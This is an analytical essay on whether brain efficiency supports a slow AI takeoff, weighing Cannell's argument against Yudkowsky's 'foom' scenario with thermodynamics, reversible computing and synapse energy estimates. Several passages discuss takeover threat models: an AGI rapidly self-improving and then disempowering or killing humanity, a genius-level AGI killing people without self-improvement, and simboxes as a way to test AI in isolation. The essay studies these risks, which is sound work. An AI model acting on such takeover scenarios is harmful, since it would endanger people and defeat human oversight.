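# Brain efficiency and the argument for a slow AI takeoff

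## The argument and its steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches humans across most intellectual work. Researchers who expect somebody to build one disagree about how long the takeoff will last, meaning the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Some expect it to take days, others years or decades. The length matters because it determines how much time people have to notice that a system has gone wrong, and to fix it, before a much stronger one arrives.

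Jacob Cannell, an engineer who posts on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), argues from the efficiency of the human brain that AI takeoff will be slow. He wrote about AGI and neuroscience between 2010 and 2015 and later returned to the subject in his free time while running a startup, according to Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). Cannell thinks evolution has already brought the brain close to the best that physics and practical engineering allow. A machine that matched the brain would therefore have little room left to improve, so he expects AI to pass the human level gradually.

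Cannell's most compact statement of the argument is a comment on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a December 2023 post by Thane Ruthenis. Ruthenis had linked to an earlier summary of his position, which was that AGI will bring a sharp jump in capability, attempts to correct mistakes by trial and error will fail, and humanity gets one shot. Cannell replied that brains already compute very efficiently and that the workable route to AGI is to engineer something like a brain. If takeoff is slow for those reasons, he wrote, "we naturally get many shots". He added that simboxes would provide many shots if nothing else did. These are closed simulated worlds in which developers would raise and test an AI that knows nothing of the outside world. He also expected no sharp jump if Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, ends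 around the time AGI arrives. He wrote that one should expect the two to coincide if brains are efficient.

This is a lot of argument for one sentence. Cannell sets out the premises at length in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), and with their help the chain runs:

1. The human brain is already near the practical limits of efficient computing.
2. Reaching brain parity, the point at which a machine matches a brain, therefore uses up most of the room for improvement.
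3. AGI will be brain-like, because physics and cost favour designs of that kind.
4. Growth in ability beyond the human level is therefore slow.
5. Developers can therefore find errors in one system and correct them in the next.

When Cannell says the brain is near "practical limits", he means that it is near a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The premise covers only ordinary, irreversible computers. In *Contra Yudkowsky*, he grants that a fully reversible computer, which avoids erasing information and so in principle need not release heat, could probably use far less energy, but he expects it to be larger, need more error correction or require exotic materials.

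The step from there to "most of the room" depends on whether the machine has matched the brain's efficiency as well as its ability. A machine could match the brain's ability while drawing 100 kilowatts, against the 10 watts or so that Cannell allots to the brain, and its engineers would still have room to cut its power use by a factor of 10,000. The room is gone only if the machine reaches parity in ability and efficiency at about the same time. Cannell thinks it will, writing that if brains are efficient, AGI first becomes feasible only near the end of Moore's law. But that timing depends on cost, and a developer willing to pay for an inefficient machine could build one sooner.

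The argument also depends more than it seems to on the premise that AGI will be brain-like. The brain's efficiency implies limits only for machines that compute in roughly the way a brain does. If a quite different design reached the same ability with a thousandth of the operations, the brain's energy use would not show how much energy that design needs. Cannell responds that, where brains are extremely efficient, any efficient intelligence will resemble them.

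### The picture Cannell is answering

Cannell argues against a scenario he calls "foom", which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In this scenario, an AGI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours, and then disempowers or kills everyone. Cannell himself says this is so dangerous because it seems to leave "one critical try" at giving the AI safe goals. People cannot learn from the first failure if it is also the last. He considers a foom possible but unlikely.

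The scenario is driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI, which then improves it further. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) traces the dispute to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected change over decades or centuries, as with the Industrial Revolution. Alexander also retells a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's. Minds that ran a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so the year and a half needed to double the density of transistors on a chip would, naively, shrink to 47 seconds. Alexander adds that at such speeds inputs other than thought would limit progress.

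In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell contrasts two cases. In the first, the brain is a million times less efficient than the practical limits allow (Yudkowsky had put the shortfall at about half a million), so chips could improve another millionfold after matching it. Cannell estimates that those roughly twenty doublings would take perhaps two decades at current rates, but an intelligence explosion could compress them into a much shorter time. In the second, the brain is already near the limits, so chips would have little room to improve after matching it, and takeoff would be slower.

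Faster thinking can shorten the time each doubling takes, but it can't raise the physical limit on how many doublings remain, so it doesn't help once that number is near zero. This is a good argument against a foom driven by better chips, but it leaves open whether something else could drive one.

### Slow and smooth

"Slow" can refer to how long a takeoff lasts or to whether it contains jumps, and the two come apart.

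Both sides have argued about the duration of takeoff using a definition by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson. In his post "Takeoff Speeds" of 24 February 2018, Christiano predicted that world output would complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A takeoff that fits this prediction is slow, and one that skips the four-year doubling is fast. World output now grows by a little under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has known.

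The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts, because any year in which output doubles also lies inside a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles. Takeoff is slow if output climbs from 100 to 200 over four years and then reaches 400 in the fifth, and fast if output grows 3 percent a year and then doubles within twelve months. According to Alexander, Christiano gave the fast case about a one-in-three chance.

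Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would show any sign of powerful AI approaching. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he says he mainly expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until everybody suddenly dies. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but a sufficiently capable AI would not need their permission.

Whether progress will be continuous is a separate question. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in ability with no slightly weaker systems before it. Christiano expects few of these because, he says, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky concedes that one can always find some kind of precursor but denies that this helps much. He points out that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed one hour before the first critical one. Alexander gives a hypothetical example in which an AI's effective IQ triples every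 year. Although the growth rate stays the same, the rise from 5 to 15 leads to a publication in a third-tier journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

A takeoff can be continuous and still finish in a day, if AI passes briefly through every intermediate level of ability. It can also be slow despite containing a jump, if AI leaps to somewhat above the human level and then stalls there for years. To correct mistakes, developers need time between one system and the next, and they need enough continuity that lessons from the earlier system apply to the later one.

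In his comment, Cannell derives his claims about both the duration and the continuity of takeoff from hardware. This is reasonable for duration but much weaker for continuity, as Ruthenis said in reply. Ruthenis expects a jump because he thinks a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He also sees an "agency overhang", meaning that today's systems already have abilities that a missing piece of architecture would let them use for their own ends. Neither point depends on the brain's efficiency or on Moore's law. He added that an AGI at the level of a human genius could probably kill off humanity even if it never improved itself.

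Cannell answered that there is no such missing piece. He says the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that the human leap came from culture, which let each person learn from all their predecessors. In his view, that leap can happen only once, and AI will not repeat it. This disagreement is about algorithms and learning, so the brain's energy use cannot settle it.

### Three factors

Cannell supplies the tool for seeing how much his premise covers. In *Contra Yudkowsky* he measures the power of an intelligence by the mutual information between the actions open to it now and the observable future states of the world: roughly, how much one learns about the future from knowing which action it picks. He then bounds that power by something like this (with "ability" in place of his symbol):

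ability = min( ability/FLOP × FLOP/joule × joules, ability/FLOP × FLOP/$ × $ )

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The "min" is there because a developer needs both enough energy and enough money, so whichever is scarcer sets the bound. The units cancel, which makes each product a piece of bookkeeping more than a law of nature. It is useful bookkeeping all the same, since anyone who predicts a takeoff has to name the factor that will grow. Where energy is the scarce resource, the change between two dates is

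growth in ability = gain in ability per FLOP × gain in FLOP per joule × gain in joules

and the same holds with dollars in place of joules. Ability per FLOP is the contribution of software: algorithms, training methods, data. FLOP per joule is the efficiency of the hardware. Joules are simply how much energy the developer can feed to the chips, which rises with more chips, more power stations or longer runs.

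Being near the physical limits of computing constrains only FLOP per joule directly. Some invented numbers show what that leaves:

| Invented case | Ability per FLOP | FLOP per joule | Joules | Growth in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hardware efficiency improves | ×1 | ×1,000,000 | ×1 | ×1,000,000 |
| Hardware efficiency stuck, the rest free | ×100 | ×1 | ×1,000 | ×100,000 |
| Hardware efficiency stuck, only software improves | ×100 | ×1 | ×1 | ×100 |
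| Hardware efficiency stuck, modest gains elsewhere | ×3 | ×1 | ×10 | ×30 |

Blocking one factor removes all six orders of magnitude in the top row, but ability can still grow by five orders of magnitude by another route. How quickly it grows depends on which factor changes. New software can run on existing chips as soon as it is finished. New chips take months or years to arrive, as Cannell notes, and power stations take at least as long.

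The factors are not independent. If a hundred times more FLOP yields only ten times more ability, then ability per FLOP has fallen tenfold, so diminishing returns to scale reduce the software term. In the version with dollars, chips can still get cheaper to make after their energy efficiency stops improving.

Cannell acknowledges that a foom needs many orders of magnitude from some combination of the factors, and that most of the uncertainty about a very rapid gain lies in software, whose efficiency *Brain Efficiency* explicitly leaves aside. For the other two factors, he argues separately that nobody can make or seize enough chips within weeks, and that evolution and human researchers have already searched the space of learning algorithms widely enough to make a hidden design many orders of magnitude better improbable. Both claims may well be right, but they are additional premises that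 the brain's efficiency does not imply. If either were false, an AGI that stayed within every physical limit in *Brain Efficiency* could still take off quickly.

### What "brain-like" can mean

Cannell also uses "brain-like" for several different things.

The most literal sense is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain from a scan of its structure. Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains. A faithful emulation would have the memories and motives of the person scanned. Cannell needs this sense when he tells Ruthenis that an AGI "very similar to uploads" requires only about as much alignment as humans do.

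Brain-inspired AI borrows principles of the brain without copying any particular brain. Cannell includes today's neural networks in this category because he regards them as simulations of brain-inspired parallel circuits. Work towards emulation could easily produce brain-inspired AI instead. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, warns that understanding pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms of cortical columns (small repeating units of the cortex), could enable neuroscience-inspired AGI before anyone emulates a specific human mind. Such an AGI might learn much as a brain does without sharing any human goals.

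Cannell also says that developers who train AI on human thoughts, in the form of text, are distilling human minds: "humans in produces humans out". The AI would resemble people in what it has learned, including, he expects, their cognitive biases. This kind of resemblance is compatible with almost any hardware or level of energy use.

The slow-takeoff argument assumes that AGI will be designed like a brain, because only a machine that computes the way a brain does inherits the brain's limits. The hope that AGI will have roughly human values depends either on AGI being a brain emulation or on a good deal of faith that training on text passes those values on. A language model that writes like a person is some evidence about what it has absorbed from people, but almost none about the minimum energy a thought requires.

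## The least energy a computation can use

A computer must release some heat whenever it erases information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961. Cannell's premise that the brain is close to the practical limits builds on Landauer's result.

A particle in a box with a wall down the middle can represent a bit, with left meaning 0 and right meaning 1. Erasing the bit means leaving the particle on the left whichever side it started on, so the box no longer shows where it started. But the laws of physics are reversible, which means that two different states of the world always develop into two different later states. The difference between the two starting states must therefore persist outside the box, in the motions of the surrounding atoms.

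Entropy measures how many microscopic states a system might be in. It equals k ln W, where W is the number of those states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If the surroundings could be in any of W states before the erasure, they could be in any of 2W afterwards: W for a bit that started as 0 and another W for a bit that started as 1. Their entropy therefore rises by

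k ln 2W − k ln W = k ln 2

To raise the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by some amount, one has to put in heat equal to T times that amount, so

heat released ≥ kT ln 2

The Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, about room temperature. That is 0.018 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt). The 10 watts that Cannell allots to the brain would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²¹ erasures a second at this limit.

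Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012 with a silica bead two micrometres across. A focused laser created two neighbouring traps for the bead, one representing 0 and the other 1. The experimenters changed the shape of the traps to drive the bead into the same one wherever it had started, and measured the heat released. The average heat fell as they slowed the cycle, and levelled off at kT ln 2. In 2016 Hong and colleagues repeated the test with arrays of magnets less than 100 nanometres across, which are closer to computer memory, and their measurement agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

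### The cost of reliability

Cannell thinks kT ln 2 is far too low a figure for any useful machine. A computer has to keep its bits as well as erase them, and heat constantly jostles whatever is storing them. If an energy barrier of height E separates 0 from 1, the chance that the bit is on the wrong side is about

error probability ≈ exp(−E/kT)

The table compares the error rates from this formula at 300 kelvin with those in *Brain Efficiency*, which gives its figure for 1 electronvolt in a footnote.

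| Energy holding the bit | exp(−E/kT) | Cannell's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 eV | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 eV | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁵ |

The two error probabilities for 1 electronvolt differ by eight orders of magnitude. Cannell applies his to a graphics processor with 10¹⁰ transistors, about half of which switch a billion times a second, and gets about two errors a month. The simple formula gives about 80 errors a second, which would make the processor useless. But the error probability falls exponentially as the barrier rises, so about 1.5 electronvolts is enough to lower it to 10⁻²⁵. Cannell's floor of roughly 1 electronvolt per bit is therefore a little low for the reliability he wants, but otherwise sound.

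He takes the formula partly from *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) by Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked on the energy limits of computers since the 1990s. Frank also puts the practical minimum at about 1 electronvolt, and explains why neither error-correcting codes nor cooling can lower it. A redundantly encoded bit needs at least as much total energy for the same reliability. A colder computer can use smaller barriers, but pumping its waste heat out into a warm room takes energy. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) makes the same point about cooling, even for an ideal refrigerator.

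One electronvolt is about 56 times the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. If every computer has to lose one electronvolt each time it changes a bit, the brain is much closer to the maximum possible energy efficiency than it would be if the minimum loss were kT ln 2.

### Whether the energy has to be lost

The forum user DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. DaemonicSigil objected that when a bit is erased, only kT ln 2 of the energy holding it in place must turn into heat, however reliable the bit was.

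Cannell wrote that kT ln 2 applies only at the "useless limit" of a 50 percent error rate, or to a switch that takes infinitely long. The 50 percent comes from setting E = kT ln 2 in the formula above. But E in that formula is the height of an energy barrier, while Landauer's kT ln 2 is the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A machine can erase a bit held by a 40 kT barrier and release less than 1 kT of heat.

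Both sides rely on Frank's paper. Cannell's energy floor comes from its second section, where Frank assumes that the machine discards all of a signal's energy at every operation. Frank drops this assumption in the third section, calling it the one loophole in his pessimistic forecast. He compares recovering the signal's energy to a hybrid car's brakes, which return some of the car's energy to the battery.

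His worked example is a bit stored as electric charge Q on a wire. An ordinary chip clears it by connecting the wire to ground, and all the stored energy becomes heat. A more careful circuit connects the wire to a supply that starts at the wire's own voltage and falls steadily to zero over a time t. If R is the resistance along the way, the heat released is

E = Q²R/t

The slower the discharge, the less energy is lost, with no lower limit. But the supply has to start at the right voltage, so the circuit must already have another record of the bit's value. If it has no other record and the information has to leave the machine, the circuit must still dissipate at least kT ln 2. Frank calculates that a circuit erasing a bit stored with 40 kT of energy could in principle recover up to 98 percent of that energy.

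Cannell answered in the comments that every conventional computer and every brain loses the whole bit energy, and that Frank's third section is about hypothetical reversible machines. He is right about existing hardware, and Frank himself wrote that the computers of his day recovered essentially no energy.

But Cannell also claimed that reliable erasure near kT ln 2 is impossible even in principle, and the evidence is against him. *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020) shows that his claim holds under "time-symmetric" control, where the sequence of adjustments to the memory is the same forwards and backwards. Reliable erasure then takes far more energy than kT ln 2, and the energy needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The paper recommends using sequences that are not symmetric. Frank, in *Reversible Computing*, likewise gives a minimum of about 100 kT for reliable irreversible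 logic "unless special adiabatic bit-erasure techniques are used" ("adiabatic" here means slow enough to lose almost no energy).

DaemonicSigil simulated one such technique. The model has four states in a row, and the middle two start at high energy, forming the wall between 0 and 1. The procedure lowers the middle states, lets the particle move into them, and then gently raises one to leave the particle in the other. In the simulation, this used about 0.8 kT of energy with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, compared with about 20 kT for the simpler method of lifting the particle over the wall. The procedure took about 1,200 times as long as a particle typically takes to hop between neighbouring states.

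Frank took a position between the two. He agreed that cleverer protocols can in theory get closer to kT ln 2, but said that they are generally slower and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the control machinery, which can be substantial. These are fair warnings about engineering, but they don't make 1 electronvolt a limit set by physics.

### Computing without erasing

Using less energy for each erasure can save at most a factor of about 56. A reversible computer could in principle save more, because it avoids most erasures.

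Ordinary logic constantly erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so nobody can recover the inputs from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. For example, a gate can pass on its first input unchanged and flip the second whenever the first is 1. Applying the same gate again restores the original pair.

A computer built from such gates soon fills up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how to remove them without erasure. The machine computes its answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards until its working memory is clear. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the intermediate results take up memory in the meantime. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* describes this as trading time and space for energy. It also warns that reversible logic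 alone doesn't guarantee a saving, because a badly built reversible circuit can still waste energy.

The circuit therefore has to switch adiabatically too. In Frank's formula, the energy lost per operation is proportional to 1/t, so a circuit that runs at half speed loses half as much on each operation. It also performs half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, chief technology officer of the London startup Vaire Computing, gave FirstPrinciples the same figure. Two half-speed chips can therefore do the work of one full-speed chip for half the power. On this scaling, a hundredfold saving at the same total speed takes a hundred times as many chips, each running a hundred times slower. AI developers could tolerate some of this slowdown because they already spread their calculations over many chips, but the extra chips would cost money.

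According to Frank, designers also need an extremely accurate model of the device and a way to send every packet of energy somewhere useful after each operation, usually back into an oscillating power supply. If an operation is to add only 0.01 k of entropy, the number of physical states the device might be in can grow by no more than about 1 percent.

Cannell expects the penalties in size and error correction to be even worse. In his comments to DaemonicSigil, he predicts that an advanced reversible computer would probably be much larger than a brain. He also expects it to be so sensitive to heat, cosmic rays and small defects that it might work well only away from Earth, because each error would cause others that take a lot of energy to erase. According to Frank's analysis, heat can be dealt with by raising the energy of each bit, which makes thermal errors exponentially rarer, and a machine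 that recovers its energy wastes almost none of the added energy. This doesn't prevent errors from cosmic rays and manufacturing defects, and nobody has built a reversible computer large enough to show how serious those errors would be.

### What engineers have built

The lowest losses have come from superconducting reversible circuits. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites examples that dissipate less than the Landauer threshold, but they run at 4 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to a warm room. According to the paper, reversible logic probably wouldn't help ordinary chips much, because they lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Making everything else on the chip lossless would cut its energy use by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.3.

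Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has developed a fully adiabatic family of logic gates on ordinary silicon and made a test chip. The most widely reported attempt is by Vaire, the company where Frank now works. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune in May that Vaire thought it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody had independently verified.

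The measured result is smaller. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank told the magazine that it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip oscillating power supply. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which dates the announcement to March, gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple capacitor array and 1.41 for an adder circuit, at 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy Ice River used, 1.41 means a saving of 29 percent, which fits the Science News figure.

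Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple. A second chip is meant to compete with ordinary designs on performance, power and area. Science News also quotes two outside engineers. Erik DeBenedictis thinks Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, because adiabatic circuits are slow and adding chips to compensate costs money. In 2026, Earley was still discussing prototypes in Physics World's *Reversible computing could help solve AI’s looming energy crisis*. Vaire's stated belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years is an ambition rather than a reliable forecast.

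A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling, and a millionfold improvement takes about twenty doublings, so Cannell's scepticism about reversible computing in the near term has held up well. His remark that almost nobody works on it is less true now, though the field is still tiny.

### Physical limits and engineering limits

*The Future of Computing* (Frank, 2005) lists the limits in order. The table uses its figures and also includes the lower estimate for reliability, about 1 electronvolt, from Frank's other 2005 paper.

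| Limit | Energy per bit operation | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage in ordinary transistors (2005 estimate) | about 31 eV | machines built from those transistors |
| Reliability | about 1 to 2.6 eV | machines that discard the energy of each bit |
| Landauer limit | 0.018 eV | machines that erase bits |
| None known | – | fully reversible machines |

Each limit applies only to machines built in a certain way. Erasing a bit at 300 kelvin takes at least 0.018 electronvolts on average, but engineers can try to erase fewer bits. The limit of 1 electronvolt also follows from physics, but it applies only to designs that discard the energy of each bit. Limits higher in the table depend more on how people currently build computers and less on what nature permits.

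Cannell's claim is about the reliability row. A commenter under DaemonicSigil's post complained that he often wrote as if the brain were near the limits of computation in general. Cannell agreed that he should specify "limits for conventional computation", but denied that this damaged his case. He wrote that someone who calculates that a planned nuclear test will not ignite the atmosphere need not prove that no future technology could. He is arguing against a foom in the near future on ordinary graphics processors, not one on reversible hardware.

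The reply is reasonable against that claim, because an AGI can't make its existing chips lose less energy per bit by rewriting its own code.

The concession weakens his argument more when the question is what a superhuman designer could eventually build. By Cannell's figures, a machine a million times more efficient than the brain would use about 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 0.06 electronvolts, for each synaptic operation. That is a sixteenth of the energy a conventional machine needs for one reliable bit, so he is right that only a reversible computer could do it. It is also more than three times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. Physics therefore doesn't rule out the disputed improvement of six orders of magnitude, and whether anyone can achieve it depends on inventions not yet made.

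Unlike a proof from thermodynamics, which would apply to every designer, the judgement that reversible machines are too big, slow and delicate applies only to designers who can't do better than present engineers. Cannell is arguing against a scenario in which the designer can. The history gives him some support, since it took about fifty years to get from Bennett's idea to a 30 percent saving. But very few people worked on the problem in those years, and Frank points out that for most of that time it was easier to keep improving ordinary chips. Their slow progress is therefore weak evidence about how fast many superhuman engineers would go. To rule out a takeoff driven by new hardware, Cannell needs a separate argument that designing, testing and manufacturing reversible machines would take years even for them.

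## Whether synapses and nerve fibres are close to the limit

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to the synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. There it makes the neuron release transmitter molecules, which open channels in the next neuron's membrane. Ions flow through the channels and make that neuron more or less likely to fire a spike. The size of this effect depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse. The brain learns in large part by changing these weights.

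Cannell thinks synapses and nerve fibres already use about as little energy as any conventional computer could. Checking this requires an estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second. Dividing the brain's power by that number gives the energy it uses per operation.

### How much the brain computes

The usual estimate of the brain's computing rate multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate at which spikes reach each one. *Brain Efficiency* uses a rate of about 0.5 spikes a second and counts each arrival as one multiplication, or at most a handful of operations. Cannell's result is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, where a synaptic operation is whatever one synapse does when one spike arrives.

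*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a wider range. Carlsmith considered four methods and consulted more than 30 experts.

The "mechanistic" method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the signals between neurons. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Carlsmith bases the firing rate mostly on energy use. Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy used per spike that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, with the higher figure covering complications such as how channels open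 and close over time, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The "functional" method starts from a task that software can already do. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second, which is roughly how fast people recognise pictures. Carlsmith then guesses how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how far the classifier falls short of human vision. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he calls the inputs "very made-up".

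The "limit" method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit. Twenty watts at body temperature is enough for at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than that, but he points out that the physics alone doesn't prove it, since the brain's operations may not resemble FLOP. The "communication" method, which he didn't vet, compares spike traffic in the brain with data traffic inside supercomputers. One such estimate, by the research group AI Impacts, is 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

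Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Cannell's estimate is well within this range, but Carlsmith was estimating how much arithmetic a computer would need. Cannell needs to know how much useful work the brain's own parts do, which could be quite different.

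There is less disagreement about power. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, half the usual figure of 20, but a factor of two hardly matters here. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found lie between the two. Carlsmith also cites a rough estimate that 40 percent of the brain's energy goes on tasks other than signalling. That would leave 12 of the 20 watts, so 10 watts is a fair figure for signalling.

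Ten watts divided by 10¹⁴ operations a second is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 620,000 electronvolts.

### Yudkowsky's half a million

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the brain is roughly half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics would allow at its temperature. His reason is that every spike lets thousands of ions through each stretch of axon and dendrite (the branching fibres on which a neuron receives signals), and the cell has to pump them back before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's main fuel. The enzyme may be close to 100 percent efficient, but every cell's metabolism depends on it and it has had over 1.5 billion years to improve, much longer than brains have had.

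Yudkowsky gives the factor of half a million in passing, without a calculation. At 20 watts and body temperature, it implies that the brain performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ useful bit erasures a second, or about 130 for each synaptic operation at Cannell's lower rate. Counting each synaptic operation as only one useful bit erasure would raise the factor to tens of millions.

Cannell attacked the claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), and the two argued about it that year in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Yudkowsky wrote that some 10,000 transmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse and are then taken up again by the cell, and that thousands of ions also flood in and get pumped out. Every one of these steps is irreversible, and he couldn't see how the process could be within three orders of magnitude of the maximum efficiency.

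Cannell pointed out to Yudkowsky that a synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, amplifies the result and updates the weight. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the job needs a "10,000-fold redundancy" of molecules and ions. Cannell's answer, in effect, is that the synapse needs that many ions to represent a number accurately, so they aren't redundant.

### Why 100,000 charge carriers

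A digital machine represents a number as a pattern of bits, while an analogue machine represents it as the amount of a physical quantity, which in a synapse is electric charge. Charge comes in separate carriers, such as ions, and heat makes each one unreliable.

Suppose that N carriers each have a probability p of ending up on the wrong side. An exact count of the carriers could take about N values and would therefore convey log₂ N bits. The errors blur the count, and the information lost is the entropy of a binomial distribution, which for large N is about half of log₂(2πe p(1 − p) N). So

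precision in bits ≈ log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe p(1 − p) N)

Neurons run on about 70 millivolts, and Cannell calculates that at so low a voltage a single carrier goes wrong at least 6 percent of the time. With p = 0.06, the factor 2πe p(1 − p) comes to 0.96, close enough to 1 to drop. That leaves

precision ≈ ½ log₂ N, or N ≈ 4^precision

Each extra bit of precision therefore takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits take 4⁸ = 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At about 0.1 electronvolts per carrier, one operation uses 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The whole brain would need roughly 0.1 to 1 watt for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

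Cannell allows up to another watt for wiring and concludes that the brain, at 10 watts, is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for its size. He supports this with estimates from biological measurements, which also put the number of ions that cross the receiving membrane in a typical transmission at about 100,000. If he is right about the precision, a transmission requires roughly the number of ions that Yudkowsky regards as wasteful.

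He makes a rougher comparison with graphics processors. He thinks they are one to two orders of magnitude from their own limits, and that the brain delivers similar throughput for a thirtieth of the power. But he measures a processor's distance from the limit by assuming that any better device would do all the same logic, so we can't tell from this measurement whether that logic was necessary.

### Three minimums for one operation

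DaemonicSigil pointed out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that no law of physics requires a machine to multiply in analogue form. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, and erasing these at 0.02 electronvolts per bit takes 0.32 electronvolts.

The table compares the brain's actual energy use with one erased bit, DaemonicSigil's figure and Cannell's.

| Minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy | Brain's use as a multiple, at 10¹⁴ operations a second | Orders of magnitude |
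|---|---|---|---|
| One erased bit | 0.018 eV | 35,000,000 | 7.5 |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication | 0.32 eV | 2,000,000 | 6.3 |
| Analogue 8-bit multiplication | 10,000 eV | 62 | 1.8 |

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each gap would be ten times smaller. The choice of minimum energy affects the gaps far more. A machine that did 10¹⁴ multiplications a second at 0.32 electronvolts each would use five millionths of a watt.

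Cannell called the 0.32 figure nonsense because it leaves out the energy a reliable bit needs and the design of a real multiplier. His objection is reasonable if the comparison is with conventional machines. The figure counts only the energy needed to erase the two inputs, so the multiplier would have to undo all its intermediate steps reversibly, whereas ordinary multipliers erase the intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Hänninen and colleagues (2011) that 8-bit multiplication on current digital designs erases at least 512 bits, and one by Sarpeshkar (1998) that it takes about 3,000 transistors.

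If a reliable bit requires 1 electronvolt, as Cannell believes, those numbers imply about 500 to 3,000 electronvolts per multiplication. The brain would then use 200 to 1,200 times the minimum energy for a conventional digital design, not counting the wires inside the multiplier. That is two to three orders of magnitude, more room for improvement than Cannell allows but much less than Yudkowsky claims.

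### What a synapse is for

The 10,000 electronvolts depend heavily on the 8 bits. Cannell gives three reasons for choosing them. Artificial neural networks need around 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, measured synapses in the hippocampus (a region important for memory) have a precision of about 5 bits, and near 8 bits digital multipliers start to beat analogue ones. Under his own formula, a few bits fewer would change the answer a great deal:

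| Precision | Carriers needed | Energy at 0.1 eV each | Brain's use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 256 | 26 eV | 24,000 |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 100 eV | 6,100 |
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,600 eV | 95 |

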